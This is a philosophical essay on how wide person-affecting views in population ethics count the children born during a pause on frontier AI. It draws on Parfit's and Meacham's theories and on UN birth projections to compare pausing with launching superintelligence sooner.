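# Wide person-affecting views and the children born during a pause on frontier AI

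## What is at stake for people when AI is paused or hurried?

A pause on frontier AI is a deliberate delay in building or deploying the most capable AI systems. Its proponents mainly want to put off superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task, until researchers know how to make it safe. Whether a pause would be good for people depends partly on which people we count. Everyone now alive has a stake in it, but children will also be born during the pause. Theories in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with choices that affect who comes to exist, disagree sharply about whether and how those children's interests bear on the choice. Person-affecting views are one family of these theories. They judge a choice by what it does for people and give no credit for adding happy people to the world.

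### How long the proposed pauses are

The word "pause" covers delays of very different lengths. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model (Nautilus, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks that pausing made little sense then, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from such weak ones. He now wants to slow down. He believes that the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly if slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their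 makers intend).

Amodei distinguishes pacing from halting. Under pacing, companies keep training models but spend longer on safeguards and let outsiders check the results. The distinction matters less for counting lives than it does in politics. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as controlling when AIs above a given capability level appear, in one country or everywhere. A measure that moves superintelligence from 2030 to 2032 therefore counts here as a two-year pause, whether or not any training run is stopped.

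The delays that Anthropic has put numbers on are much shorter than two years. At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and sketched a law to slow it instead. The law might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this wait for itself and has also delayed pretraining its next model, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks. Olle Häggström, who wants development to stop altogether, finds the 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). He supposes for the sake of argument that six more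 generations of Anthropic's models come before the danger point, in which case the 14-day waits would total twelve weeks.

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers, including the Berkeley professors William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, published a plan for a pause of perhaps ten years. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones, so people could keep using the AI they already have. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) doesn't give a specific length, but he holds that "many years of slowdown" are necessary to make the risk very small, and he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible.

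Some proposals would restrict AI development until a condition is met, with no fixed end date. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November that developers agree on capability limits and stay below them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. He did not say where the first limit should lie or when it should start, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause the most advanced development until a new federal department sets safety rules, and would permanently prohibit superintelligence (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Associated Press).

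Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), propose the longest pause. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, would ban work towards superintelligence in every member state and is "of unlimited duration". Members would review it every three years, and a state could leave after twelve months' notice, but only if it gave up or disabled the hardware it would need to build superintelligence. However, Nick Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

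None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. The Sanders–Casar bill was still in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders means to revive it when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats made large gains in the midterm elections, which may help, but President Trump opposes broad restrictions. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would require. They do not ask for a delay of any particular length.

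### The two sides of the ledger

We can simplify by treating superintelligence as arriving on a single day, the launch. Bostrom does the same, while granting that the real process may be gradual. A launch may go well, or it may end in catastrophe, which here means that it kills everyone then alive.

If AI is paused, people may die waiting for cures it would have brought sooner. Amodei writes that his own father died of a disease for which a cure came just a few years later. If a successful launch of superintelligence would bring cures for most of what now kills people, including ageing, each year of delay would mean many more such deaths. Bostrom puts current deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. That figure is closer to an upper limit on the deaths a year's pause would cause, because superintelligence would not save everybody and existing AI would go on helping medicine in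 the meantime. The time it takes for cures to arrive after a launch does not lower the number of deaths caused by a pause, because the pause delays the cures by as long as it delays the launch.

A catastrophe would kill everyone now alive, a little over eight billion people. The sixty-two million who die each year are about three quarters of one per cent of that. A one-year pause would therefore save as many living people as it lost, in expectation, if it cut the chance of catastrophe by about three quarters of a percentage point. This count is crude because it ignores how many years of life each person would lose. In Bostrom's timing model, which does count years, the best delay is mostly less than a decade and often zero.

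Amodei thinks that waiting a year or two could make AI much safer. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, and on his account a short pause would leave much of the danger in place. Yudkowsky and Soares regard disaster as close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, so on their view a long pause would give up almost nothing. Amodei also worries that during an outright pause authoritarian states would build AI first, so it would still be launched, but under their control.

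Bostrom compares the decision to launch AI to that of a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether and when to have a dangerous operation. A better surgeon may be available next year, but the disease may kill the patient first. Opponents of a rapid launch often liken it to Russian roulette, which Bostrom thinks is misleading because a roulette player who puts the gun down goes home healthy. The surgery analogy suits people alive today, since all of them are ageing. It fits less well for people not yet conceived, who have no illness to treat and may never exist.

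### Making people happy and making happy people

Most of us think a couple who would be good parents do nothing wrong if they decide not to have a child, even if their child would have had a happy life. Their decision leaves nobody worse off, and it is hard to see how there could be a wrong without a victim. The philosopher Jan Narveson expressed this idea in 1973, writing that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

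The neutrality principle, a more exact version of the slogan's second half, is that, other things equal, we are permitted but not required to create people who would have good lives. From here on, a person-affecting view is any view that implies this principle. The qualification "other things equal" is needed because a couple might have a duty to have a child for someone else's sake, for example if an heir would stop a war, without owing anything to the child. Most people who hold such a view also believe that we are required not to create people whose lives would be bad.

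Some people find neutrality unattractive. The child the couple decided against would have had friendships, discoveries and pleasures, the same things that make existing lives worth living, and it can seem arbitrary to give them no weight. Impersonal views do give them weight, because on these views the value of an outcome depends on how much good it contains, whoever enjoys it. The simplest version adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives.

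Whether all possible future generations count makes a large difference for AI. If they do, the main loss in a catastrophe is everyone who would have come afterwards, and the harm from a few years' delay can look small by comparison. Under neutrality, there is no duty to create those generations for their own sake, so the people who die during the delay count for relatively more.

Bostrom uses "person-affecting perspective" to mean one that focuses on the interests of existing people, and his results are about them. The neutrality principle does not limit moral concern to existing people. A couple may be free not to have a child, but they would still do wrong if they had one and neglected it. Similarly, someone can deny any duty to create the children of 2031 and still hold that, since there will be children then, it matters how their lives go. The obstacle to this view is a puzzle about who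 those children are.

### The non-identity problem

A woman is taking a medicine for a few months. If she conceives now, her child will have painful migraines for life. If she waits until she finishes the medicine, she will have a child without them. She does not want to wait, and has a daughter who suffers from migraines but is on the whole glad to be alive.

It seems that the woman should have waited to have a child. But waiting would not have been better for her daughter, because a different egg and sperm cell would have produced a different child. The daughter's only alternative was never to exist. Many supporters of person-affecting views accept that existing cannot be better or worse for a person than never existing, and that one outcome cannot be better than another unless it is better for somebody. Together, these claims imply that waiting would have been no better, which most people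 find hard to believe. Derek Parfit gave the classic treatment of this difficulty in 1984 and called it the non-identity problem. A growing number of philosophers accept the conclusion and say that the woman did nothing wrong.

A pause on AI raises the same problem for nearly every child on Earth. Who we are depends on which sperm cell met which egg, and very small changes in timing can alter that. Suppose a pause begins in 2027. An engineer who would have moved to Texas to build a data centre stays in Ohio and marries someone else. Smaller changes also affect who is born. A couple stay up half an hour later to watch the news about the pause, and that night they conceive a different child from the one they would have had. That child changes other people's schedules by waking the neighbours and filling a nursery place, and those people have different children too. No one knows how fast these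 effects spread, but for a policy that makes headlines in every country, it will probably take a few years at most before hardly any newborn would have existed without the pause.

Suppose that the launch would come in 2030 without the pause and in 2032 with it. In the world without a pause, Ana is born in 2029 and dies a year later when the launch goes wrong. In the world with a pause, Ben is born early in 2031 and dies that winter of an infection that a successful launch in 2030 would have made curable. Neither child would have existed under the other policy, so our choice of policy makes neither of them worse off. Although an infant dies in each world, neither death counts against either policy if we look only for particular people whom our choice makes worse off.

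Person-affecting views differ on what to do about this. A narrow view compares outcomes only for the same individuals. On this view, Ana's death is no reason to have paused and Ben's is no reason to have hurried, because neither had anything to gain from the other policy.

A necessitarian view counts only people who will exist whichever option we choose. When the choice is whether to pause AI, those people are roughly everyone already alive or in the womb.

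A wide view lets different possible people stand in for one another across outcomes. The woman's daughter can then stand in for the child without migraines whom she might have had, and a child born in 2029 without a pause for a child born in 2029 with one. (Parfit, Caspar Hare and Christopher Meacham have each proposed a theory of this general kind, and the theories differ over who stands in for whom.)

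A necessitarian need only weigh the deaths that occur during a pause against the reduction in risk for people already alive. Someone with a wide person-affecting view must also count the children born in the next few years. A catastrophe threatens these children along with everyone else, and a pause delays any benefits superintelligence would bring them. The question is whether including children not yet conceived changes the verdict reached by considering only people alive now.

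## How do wide views count people whose identity depends on the choice?

The intuition behind person-affecting views is that "what is bad must be bad for someone", a phrase of Parfit's quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*. By that standard, the woman who did not wait to conceive seems to do nothing wrong, and supporters of narrow views accept this. Most supporters of wide views keep the phrase but interpret it more broadly. Caspar Hare and Christopher Meacham broadened "someone", while Parfit, late in life, broadened "bad for", so that an outcome can count against our choice because it is less good for the people in it than another outcome would have been for other people.

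### Being born as a benefit

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) imagines a similar choice with more at stake. If a woman called Clare conceives a child now, the child will have a disease that causes no trouble until it kills them at forty. If she waits two months, she will conceive a different child, who will live to eighty.

Parfit's explanation of why Clare should wait starts from the philosopher Jeff McMahan's claim that causing someone to exist is good for her if her life is worth living. Parfit calls this an existential benefit. The usual objection is that a benefit has to leave a person better off than she would otherwise have been, and nobody would have been badly off by never existing. Parfit replies that benefits are intrinsic. Having friends is better than having none, but friendship is good because of what it is like, and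 it would be just as good if there were nothing to compare it with. He also argues that if we caused Sam to exist and to suffer for fifty years, that would be bad for Sam, even though there would otherwise have been no Sam to be better off. He finds it hard to see how anyone could accept that a life can be bad for someone in this way but deny that a life can be good for someone in the same way.

Under Parfit's Wide Principle, an outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less, whoever they are. If Clare conceives now, that is not worse for her child, but it benefits that child less than waiting would have benefited the different child she would have had later.

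Parfit believes we go wrong if we look only at the people who exist in both outcomes. Suppose Mary lives to seventy and Kate to fifty in one outcome, while Kate lives to sixty and Ruth to twenty-five in the other. Only Kate exists in both, and she does better in the second. A narrow principle therefore favours the second outcome, although the people in it live a total of 85 years, compared with 120 in the first.

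The Wide Principle ranks outcomes but does not settle how we should act. Parfit connects the two by claiming that it is wrong to make things go much worse if we could have done something else that was worse for nobody, violated no one's rights and had no other moral flaw. Clare could have waited without wronging anyone, so she ought to have waited.

### Whoever my child will be

When we say that Clare's choice is worse for her child, Parfit points out, "her child" may refer to one particular person or to whoever turns out to be Clare's child. The claim is true only in the second sense. Parfit mentions the ambiguity to explain why people overlooked the non-identity problem for so long. Hare (2007), in *Voices from another world*, bases a solution on it. A good parent cares about whoever her child will be, and a woman with that concern has a reason to wait. Philosophers call this kind of concern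 *de dicto*, meaning that it attaches to a description and applies to whoever fits it.

In Hare's example, a safety officer named Tess sets regulations that affect both who has accidents and how badly they are hurt. Most of last year's accident victims would not have been in an accident at all if she had acted otherwise, so she did not make things better for them. But as a group, they are healthier than the people who would have been the victims instead. It seems clear that Tess has done her job well, because her job was to make things better for accident victims, whoever they turned out to be.

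Tess's concern is appropriate partly because of her post, and a parent's concern is appropriate for a similar reason. The rest of us may not be obliged to care in this way about people identified only by a description. But a government deciding whether to pause AI is more like Tess than like a bystander. Health ministries already plan for the babies of the next decade without knowing who they will be.

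Concern for whoever fits a description may also not be concern for persons at all. In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham notes that the judgement about the mother is no longer person-affecting on Hare's reading. He thinks that when people say she would have given "him" a better start in life, they have one child in mind. Wolf goes further in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, arguing that the same child can be born either impaired or healthy. He thinks identity across possible worlds is too vague for the fine distinctions that the non-identity problem needs, and if he is right, the problem does not arise.

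Johann Frick's *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry* (2020) reaches similar verdicts by comparing procreation with promising. We have reason to keep the promises we make, but no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them. Frick thinks our reasons to make a person's life go well similarly depend on that person existing. A couple who have no child therefore don't go against these reasons, but a couple who have a miserable child do. Someone who is going to have a child in any case has reason to have the one whose life will go better. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, also distinguishes between kinds of reason. On his view, the suffering in a new life gives us a reason that can require us not to create it, while its happiness gives us a reason that can only make creating it permissible.

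### Meacham's rule of least harm

Meacham's 2012 theory is the most exact of the wide views, which helps when counting births. He gives each life a number for how well it goes as a whole, and a life below zero is not worth living. He assumes that the person choosing knows what each option will lead to, so we need to extend his theory before applying it to a risk of catastrophe.

Take everyone who exists in some outcome. For each of them, find the highest well-being that she has in any outcome we could bring about. Meacham calls this her peak. The outcome harms her by the amount by which she falls short of it, and we add up the shortfalls:

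harm of an outcome = the sum, over everyone who exists in it, of (her peak − her well-being in that outcome)

An option is permissible if and only if no other option does less harm. Suppose we can give two people +10 each, or give the first +15 and the second 0. Their peaks, the most each could get, are +15 and +10. The equal outcome leaves the first person 5 units short of their peak, and the unequal one leaves the second person 10 units short. Since these shortfalls are the harms, we must choose the equal outcome.

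Meacham extends the rule to people who exist in only some outcomes by assigning them zero welfare where they don't exist. He uses this zero only to find a person's peak. Someone who doesn't exist in an outcome adds nothing to the harm done there, however good her life would have been. Suppose we can create nobody, or create two people, one at +5 and one at −5. The happy person is at her peak if she exists, so creating her does no harm. The unhappy person's peak is zero, which she has if she never exists, so creating her does 5 units of harm. Creating nobody does no harm, so the rule requires it, no matter how happy the happy person would be.

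So far the rule does not help with the non-identity problem. Meacham takes a case of Parfit's in which a 14-year-old girl decides to have a child. Because she is too young to look after it well, the child has a hard life, though one worth living. Had she waited until she was 21, she would have had a different child with a much better life. Meacham assigns the girl a welfare of +10 either way, the first child +5 and the second +10. If we treat the two children as different people, each is at her peak in the only outcome where she exists, so neither option does harm and the girl may choose either. If we treat the second child as standing in for the first, the first child's peak is +10. She falls five short of it if she is born, so the girl ought to wait.

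### Who stands in for whom

The answer depends on when one person may stand in for another. Meacham borrows the idea of a counterpart from the philosopher David Lewis. On Lewis's account, Bob could have been a plumber if, in some possible world, someone who resembles him closely enough is a plumber. That person is Bob's counterpart. How close the resemblance must be depends on the conversation. We treat the later child as the earlier one's counterpart when we say that the girl's child would have had a better start if she had waited, but we stop doing so when a philosopher insists that nobody could have come from a different egg and sperm.

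Meacham does not want the girl's duty to depend on who is talking, so he proposes a fixed way of pairing people for moral purposes. To assess one outcome against another, we look for a pairing that meets four conditions:

1. Each person has at most one counterpart in the other outcome, and no two people share one.
2. Anyone who exists before the choice has as her counterpart someone with exactly the same history up to that moment. In practice this is herself.
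3. As many people as possible have counterparts.
4. No other pairing that meets the first three conditions would give the outcome less harm.

Meacham calls the third condition saturation, and a pairing that satisfies all four conditions is a saturating counterpart relation. In the girl's case, the second condition pairs her with herself. Each child is then the only unpaired person in the outcome where she exists, so the third condition pairs the two children even if they have nothing else in common.

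Some people will object that a stranger who takes your place isn't you, and that harm to you can't consist in a stranger's being better off. Meacham is willing to give the relation another name and reserve "counterpart" for Lewis's. He finds it reasonable to complain that his view is then only "person-affecting-ish", but he thinks a view that solves Parfit's problems is interesting whatever we call it. Those who reject counterpart theory altogether could still follow the procedure, though they would have less motivation for it.

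When there are two options with the same number of people in each, Meacham's rule requires us to choose the one with greater total well-being. Each person is paired with someone in the other outcome, and the peak for both is the higher of their two well-being levels. The peaks therefore add up to the same sum in both outcomes, so the outcome with greater total well-being falls short of that sum by less. The result is the same however we pair people.

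In the simplest case, where we choose which of two children will exist and nobody else is affected, Parfit, Hare and Frick agree with Meacham in favouring the child who will be better off. If the same number of children were born in 2029 with a pause as without one, all four would compare how well the two groups' lives went and would give no weight to the fact that the children were different.

Wide views may still differ on how much an unborn child matters compared with someone already here. Parfit imagines that Jack is seventy and about to die. We can let him die, in which case Jane will later exist and live to eighty, or we can give him one more year, in which case Sally will exist instead of Jane and live to sixty. If each year of life counts as one unit, Meacham's rule favours letting Jack die. Giving him his year does 20 units of harm, because Sally lives twenty years less than Jane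 would have, while letting him die does only one. Parfit agrees that the outcome with Jane is better, but he finds it fairly plausible that we ought to save Jack anyway, just as we may save our own child rather than several strangers. He warns, however, that if each generation favours those already alive, the quality of life may fall from one generation to the next until they have together wrecked the Earth.

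### Extra people

Views that agree about which child to have can disagree about whether to have one more. Meacham considers a choice between two outcomes involving only people who don't yet exist. The first outcome has one person, at +10. The second has two, one at +10 and one at +5. One of these two must be paired with the person in the first outcome, but the first three conditions don't determine which.

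If we pair the person at +5 with the person in the first outcome, the person at +5 has a peak of +10 and falls 5 short, so the second outcome does 5 units of harm. If we pair the person at +10 instead, nobody falls short. The person at +5 then has no counterpart, so her alternative counts as zero and +5 is her peak. The fourth condition selects this pairing. Neither outcome does any harm, so we may choose either. The extra person gives us no reason to bring about the second outcome.

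Adding people cannot make up for a loss to others either. Meacham compares ten people at +10 with twenty people at +9. Ten of the twenty have counterparts at +10 in the smaller population, so each is one unit worse off than they could have been. The other ten are as well off as they could be. Choosing the larger population therefore causes 10 units of harm, and choosing the smaller causes none. On this view, we must choose the smaller population, although its total well-being is 100 and the larger one's is 180.

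Parfit would probably choose the larger group in Meacham's example. For cases where numbers differ, he divides his Wide Principle into two parts. The resulting Wide Dual Principle favours an outcome if people receive a greater total of benefits in it, and also if each person receives more. So 2N people at level 100 are better than N people at level 100, since each person does equally well and the total is greater. N people at level 100 are better than 2N people at level 50, since the total is the same and each person has more. When the two parts conflict, Parfit offers only a rough rule that a much greater gain of one kind outweighs a slight loss of the other. In Meacham's example, moving from ten people to twenty gives each person a tenth less but raises the total by 80 per cent. Parfit finds it harder to say whether N people at level 100 are better or worse than 2N people at level 75, and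 he leaves that case open.

Masny (2019), in *On Parfit's Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle*, compares the principle's two parts, the benefit to each person and the benefit to all, to the tastiness and healthiness of a meal. We can't reduce either to the other, but a meal that is much tastier and only slightly less healthy is plausibly better overall. A second helping doesn't make a meal tastier. Likewise, adding people who are as well off as the rest leaves the benefit to each unchanged but increases the benefit to all.

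If extra lives count as benefits, enough of them might outweigh any loss in how well each person lives. In 1984 Parfit rejected a wide principle based on totals because it seemed to lead to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that many people with excellent lives would be a worse outcome than some far larger number of people with lives barely worth living. He thought the Dual Principle avoids this conclusion. A hundred billion people at level 1 have a hundred times the total well-being of a million people at level 1,000, but each has a thousand times less, and Parfit gives that loss more weight. Masny argues that even the best version of the principle cannot avoid the conclusion. On Masny's reading, Parfit's example compares these two ratios. With ten trillion people at level 1, the total is ten thousand times that of the small population, which outweighs the thousandfold loss to each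 person. Masny still thinks that someone who accepts the Dual Principle can embrace the conclusion with a better conscience.

Parfit's view may not be person-affecting in the sense defined earlier, on which we are permitted but not required to create people with good lives. If extra happy people make an outcome much better, and creating them would be worse for nobody and wrong in no other way, then Parfit's claim about wrongness seems to imply that we must create them. We could keep his ranking of outcomes but hold that we may choose the worse one when the only people who would have gained from the better one never exist. Parfit would have rejected this, because he thinks people would act wrongly if they all gave up having children in order to live for a thousand years, so that human history ended with them.

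Hare's and Frick's accounts are closer to Meacham's on this point. For Hare, if a couple have no child, nobody fits the description "whoever our child will be", so nobody fares badly under it. For Frick, the couple's reasons depend on a condition that has not been met.

### Pairing children by date of birth

A pause changes when children are born as well as who they are. Meacham's four conditions don't mention dates, which he regards as a merit. Parfit had called it absurd to suppose that it could matter morally whether a given number of equally happy people live at the same time or one after another. Meacham's conditions pair each person in one of these worlds with an equally happy person in the other, whenever they live, so no one is harmed in either world.

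It is natural to pair children differently when thinking about a pause, and to let a child born in 2029 without a pause stand in for a child born in 2029 with one. This treats "a child born in 2029" as a role, a place in the future population that different people could fill. Pairing by role fits well with Hare's argument, since a role is a description. It is a further assumption if we start from Meacham's theory, and it can change the verdict. Take the case of the extra person again and give the children dates of birth:

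| | Child born in 2029 | Child born in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | +10 | nobody |
| Pause | +5 | +10 |

Meacham's conditions pair the two children at +10, although they are born two years apart. Neither policy then does any harm, so we may choose either. If we instead pair children by role, the child born in 2029 under the pause is 5 units worse off than the child who would have been born that year without it. The pause then does 5 units of harm, so we must not pause.

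Critics may also object that Meacham's fourth condition, which produced the first verdict, looks ad hoc, as though he added it to get the verdicts he wanted. Ordinarily we would decide who corresponds to whom and then ask who is worse off. Under the fourth condition, we instead choose the correspondence that results in the least harm. The child at +5 would have a complaint if her counterpart were at +10, but the condition removes it by giving her no counterpart.

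Meacham's best reply is that something has to settle who is paired with whom. His first three conditions leave many pairings open, and as the example shows, some of these give conflicting verdicts about the same choice. He also says we have to judge a pairing rule together with the moral theory that uses it, not on its own. The test is whether the two give stable and plausible verdicts and pair people in a way not too far from our ordinary judgements. I think this shows that the theory needs a tie-breaker, but a date of birth could serve as one too. Meacham grants that extra matching conditions, applied before the fourth, would bring the pairings closer to our intuitions, and that some of the resulting theories might give verdicts at least as plausible as his own.

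The verdict also depends on whether the date takes priority over saturation. Suppose that without a pause one child is born in 2029 at +10 and another in 2031 at +5, and that with a pause one is born in 2031 at +10 and another in 2033 at +5. If we pair only children born in the same year, the two children of 2031 are the only pair. The one born without a pause is 5 units worse off than the other, and no one else has a shortfall, so we must pause. Yet both policies lead to one child at +10 and one at +5, and only the dates differ. This verdict is close to the conclusion that Parfit found absurd. If we put saturation first, we must also pair the two remaining children. Each policy then does 5 units of harm, and we may choose either.

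Roles can be broad, like "a child born in 2030", narrower, like "a child born in Ohio in 2030", or narrower still, like "this couple's second child". A pause will leave more roles empty if they are narrower, because a particular couple may never meet. The breadth of the roles doesn't affect Meacham's verdict when there are two policies with equally many people under each and everyone has a counterpart. If more children are born under one policy, some child has no counterpart, and the verdict can depend on which child that is.

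## How many children will be born during a pause, and would as many be born without one?

Wide views mostly agree when the same number of people exist whatever we choose, and disagree when the numbers differ. So they are easier to apply to a pause on AI if about as many children will be born with the pause as without it. That is a safe assumption for most policies. A tax reform, for example, changes who will be born but is unlikely to change the number of births by much. With AI, the assumption holds well until somebody launches superintelligence, and it fails completely if the launch kills everyone.

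### The number of births

The standard source is the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024*. The French demographic institute INED reproduces the UN projections on its page *All countries*, which gives a world population of 8.30 billion for 2026 and 16 births per thousand people, or a little over 132 million births a year (about four a second). Statistics Times (2025) lists the UN figures by year and shows births rising slowly from 132.6 million in 2027 to 134.9 million in 2036. In *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, Ritchie and Mathieu (2023) describe the same projections as showing births staying around 135 million a year for two decades, then slowly declining.

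Suppose a pause begins in January 2027. Adding up the yearly figures gives the number of children born before it ends:

| Length of pause | Births during it | World population at its end | Births as a share of that population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 133 million | 8.40 billion | 1.6% |
| 2 years | 265 million | 8.47 billion | 3.1% |
| 10 years | 1.34 billion | 8.98 billion | 15% |
| 50 years | 6.52 billion | 10.3 billion | 64% |

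The shares are a little too high, because some of the children born during the pause will have died before it ends. About five million children under five die each year, which is less than 4 per cent of births. The overstatement is larger for a fifty-year pause, because the oldest people born during it will be nearly fifty when it ends, and more of them will have died.

During a short pause, more people will be born than will die. The UN expects 64.6 million deaths in 2027, about one for every two births. The ratio of births to deaths falls as the world's population ages, and the UN projects that deaths will overtake births in 2084.

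These figures are fairly reliable over ten years. Nearly all the women who will give birth before 2037 are already alive, and the UN expects the number of women of childbearing age to grow from nearly 2.0 billion in 2024 to about 2.2 billion in the late 2050s. That growth roughly offsets the fall in births per woman. The UN Population Division considers population change far more predictable than technological change, at least in the short and medium term.

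The fifty-year figure is much less reliable. By the 2060s many parents will be people born during the pause, and no one knows how many children they will want. Within a decade, the UN lowered its forecast for the world population in 2100 by about 700 million, partly because women in China and some other large countries were having fewer children than it had expected. But such an error would usually raise or lower births under both policies, so it affects the size of the group more than the comparison between the policies.

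### Different children, similar numbers

If governments announce a pause in January 2027, nearly every child born before October would have been born without it too, because the parents will have conceived them before the announcement. After that, the pause will quickly change which children are born, because even small delays lead couples to conceive different children.

We can't measure how quickly a pause changes which children are conceived, because we can't observe the same year without the pause. But suppose that each month it disturbs the timing of conception for one in five of the couples it has not yet affected. After twelve months, only 7 per cent of conceptions would also have happened without the pause, and the children conceived then will be born in the autumn of 2028. If the pause disturbs only one in ten each month, it takes two years to reach about the same point. The true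 rate could be even lower at first in places where AI policy has little effect on daily life, but it would rise as the disturbances spread.

These changes have almost no effect on the total. Chance determines which sperm reaches the egg, but the number of births depends on how many people want children and are able to have them, which staying up late to watch the news doesn't change. A couple who miss their chance one night will often conceive a month or two later. Luck also evens out over so many couples. If each birth were an independent matter of chance, and a year with 133 million expected births could happen twice, the two totals would typically differ by about 16,000 (the square root of twice the expected number), or one birth in eight thousand.

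### What could change the total

A policy can change the total number of births if it changes people's lives enough to affect whether they have children. However, under many proposals for a pause, people would keep using existing AI. Its effects on family life would occur with or without a pause, so only the further effects of newer AI matter to the comparison.

Job losses are the best-documented way AI might reduce births. *Industrial Robots and Regional Fertility in European Countries* (Matysiak, Bellani and Bogusz, 2023) reviews research showing that people postpone or forgo children when unemployment rises or work becomes insecure, especially where the state gives little support to people who lose their jobs. Births don't always recover when employment does. American fertility kept falling after the 2008 recession even though unemployment dropped steeply, apparently because many displaced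 workers had ended up in worse jobs. A pause might spare some people this insecurity for a few years, but it might also create insecurity if it ended an investment boom and brought on a downturn.

Industrial robots, the nearest precedent for AI, have so far affected who has children more than how many are born. *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility* (Anelli, Giuntella and Stella, 2024) finds that in American regions more exposed to robots, married couples had fewer children and unmarried women had more, while the overall fertility rate did not change. *Robots Jobs and Optimal Fertility Timing* finds no significant effect on women's average age at first birth in European regions. Births came earlier in regions with many low-skilled or high-skilled workers and later among medium-skilled people. But industrial robots do a narrow range of jobs, and AI that could do most office work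 might have a much larger effect.

Changes in working life can also raise births. In *Work from Home and Fertility*, Davis, Aksoy and colleagues (2026) estimate that the lasting rise in home working since the pandemic led to 68,000 extra American births in 2024, nearly 2 per cent of the country's total, if the association they find is causal. AI may allow more people to work from home, but Adserà (2025) notes in *Artificial intelligence and fertility* that it also gives employers new ways to monitor staff and schedule their hours, which could leave parents on call around the clock. She thinks the net effect could go either way. She also cites a survey in which 65 AI researchers estimated that within a decade machines could take over 39 per cent of the time people spend on domestic tasks, but much less of the time they spend on care. That might make having children easier, though the forecast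 is not evidence about births.

The strongest evidence that a new technology can reduce births concerns the smartphone. Until February 2011 only AT&T sold the iPhone in the United States, so Myers and Hooper (2026), in *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, compared places with better and worse AT&T coverage. They estimate that access to an iPhone cut births by 4.5 to 8 per cent among women aged 15 to 19 and by 3.2 to 6.6 per cent among those aged 20 to 24, with smaller falls at older ages. They found no such effect from the coverage of Verizon and Sprint, which did not yet sell the phone. They attribute between a third and a half of the 22 per cent fall in American fertility since 2007 to the iPhone. If they are right, the iPhone lowered the country's fertility rate by about a tenth.

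Myers and Hooper think people with iPhones met less often in person and had less sex. AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or lover, could plausibly have the same effect, but this is still conjecture. The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* reports a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. Fifteen per cent of them regularly used a chatbot as a simulated romantic partner, and those who did tended to have worse relationships. Brian Willoughby, a family researcher at Brigham Young University, told Deseret News (2026) that it isn't clear whether the chatbots harm relationships or people in bad relationships turn to chatbots.

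Superintelligence might change family life far more than any of this, but we have only theory about how. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) describes an economic model in which AI raises fertility slightly by raising incomes, while longer lives lower it. A successful launch might bring both higher incomes and longer lives. It might also let women have children much later in life. The UN projects that by the late 2030s, half the women in countries whose populations have already peaked will be too old to conceive naturally, so a treatment that extended their fertile years could lead to many extra births. But people who can wait longer to have children may do so. The Institute for Family Studies' *Why innovations in fertility care could further delay childbearing* (2026) raises this possibility about today's AI-assisted treatment and describes such treatment as unlikely to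 reverse population decline.

We can at least work out how much an effect of a given size would matter. Suppose superintelligence arrives on 1 January 2030 without a pause and on 1 January 2032 with one. Suppose a successful launch immediately raises or lowers conceptions by a tenth, about as much as the iPhone may have lowered American fertility over many years. Children conceived before a 2030 launch would be born until about the end of September, so the change could affect only fifteen months of births before 2032. It would add about 17 million children to the 267 million expected in those two years, or subtract as many. That is a large number of children, but the totals with and without a pause would still differ by only about 6 per cent.

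### If the launch kills everyone

A catastrophe ends all births, which makes a much larger difference. In the same example, about 398 million children will be born from the start of 2027 to the end of 2029. Call them early-born children. They are born under either policy, because neither launch has happened yet. Later-born children are the 267 million due in 2030 and 2031. With a pause, they are born before anyone knows how the launch will turn out. Without one, they are born only if the launch succeeds. (Ana, born in 2029, was an early-born child, and Ben, born in 2031, a later-born one.)

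| | Launch succeeds | Launch ends in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **No pause** (launch in January 2030) | Early-born and later-born children live on | Early-born children die; later-born children are never born |
| **Pause** (launch in January 2032) | Early-born and later-born children live on | Early-born and later-born children die |

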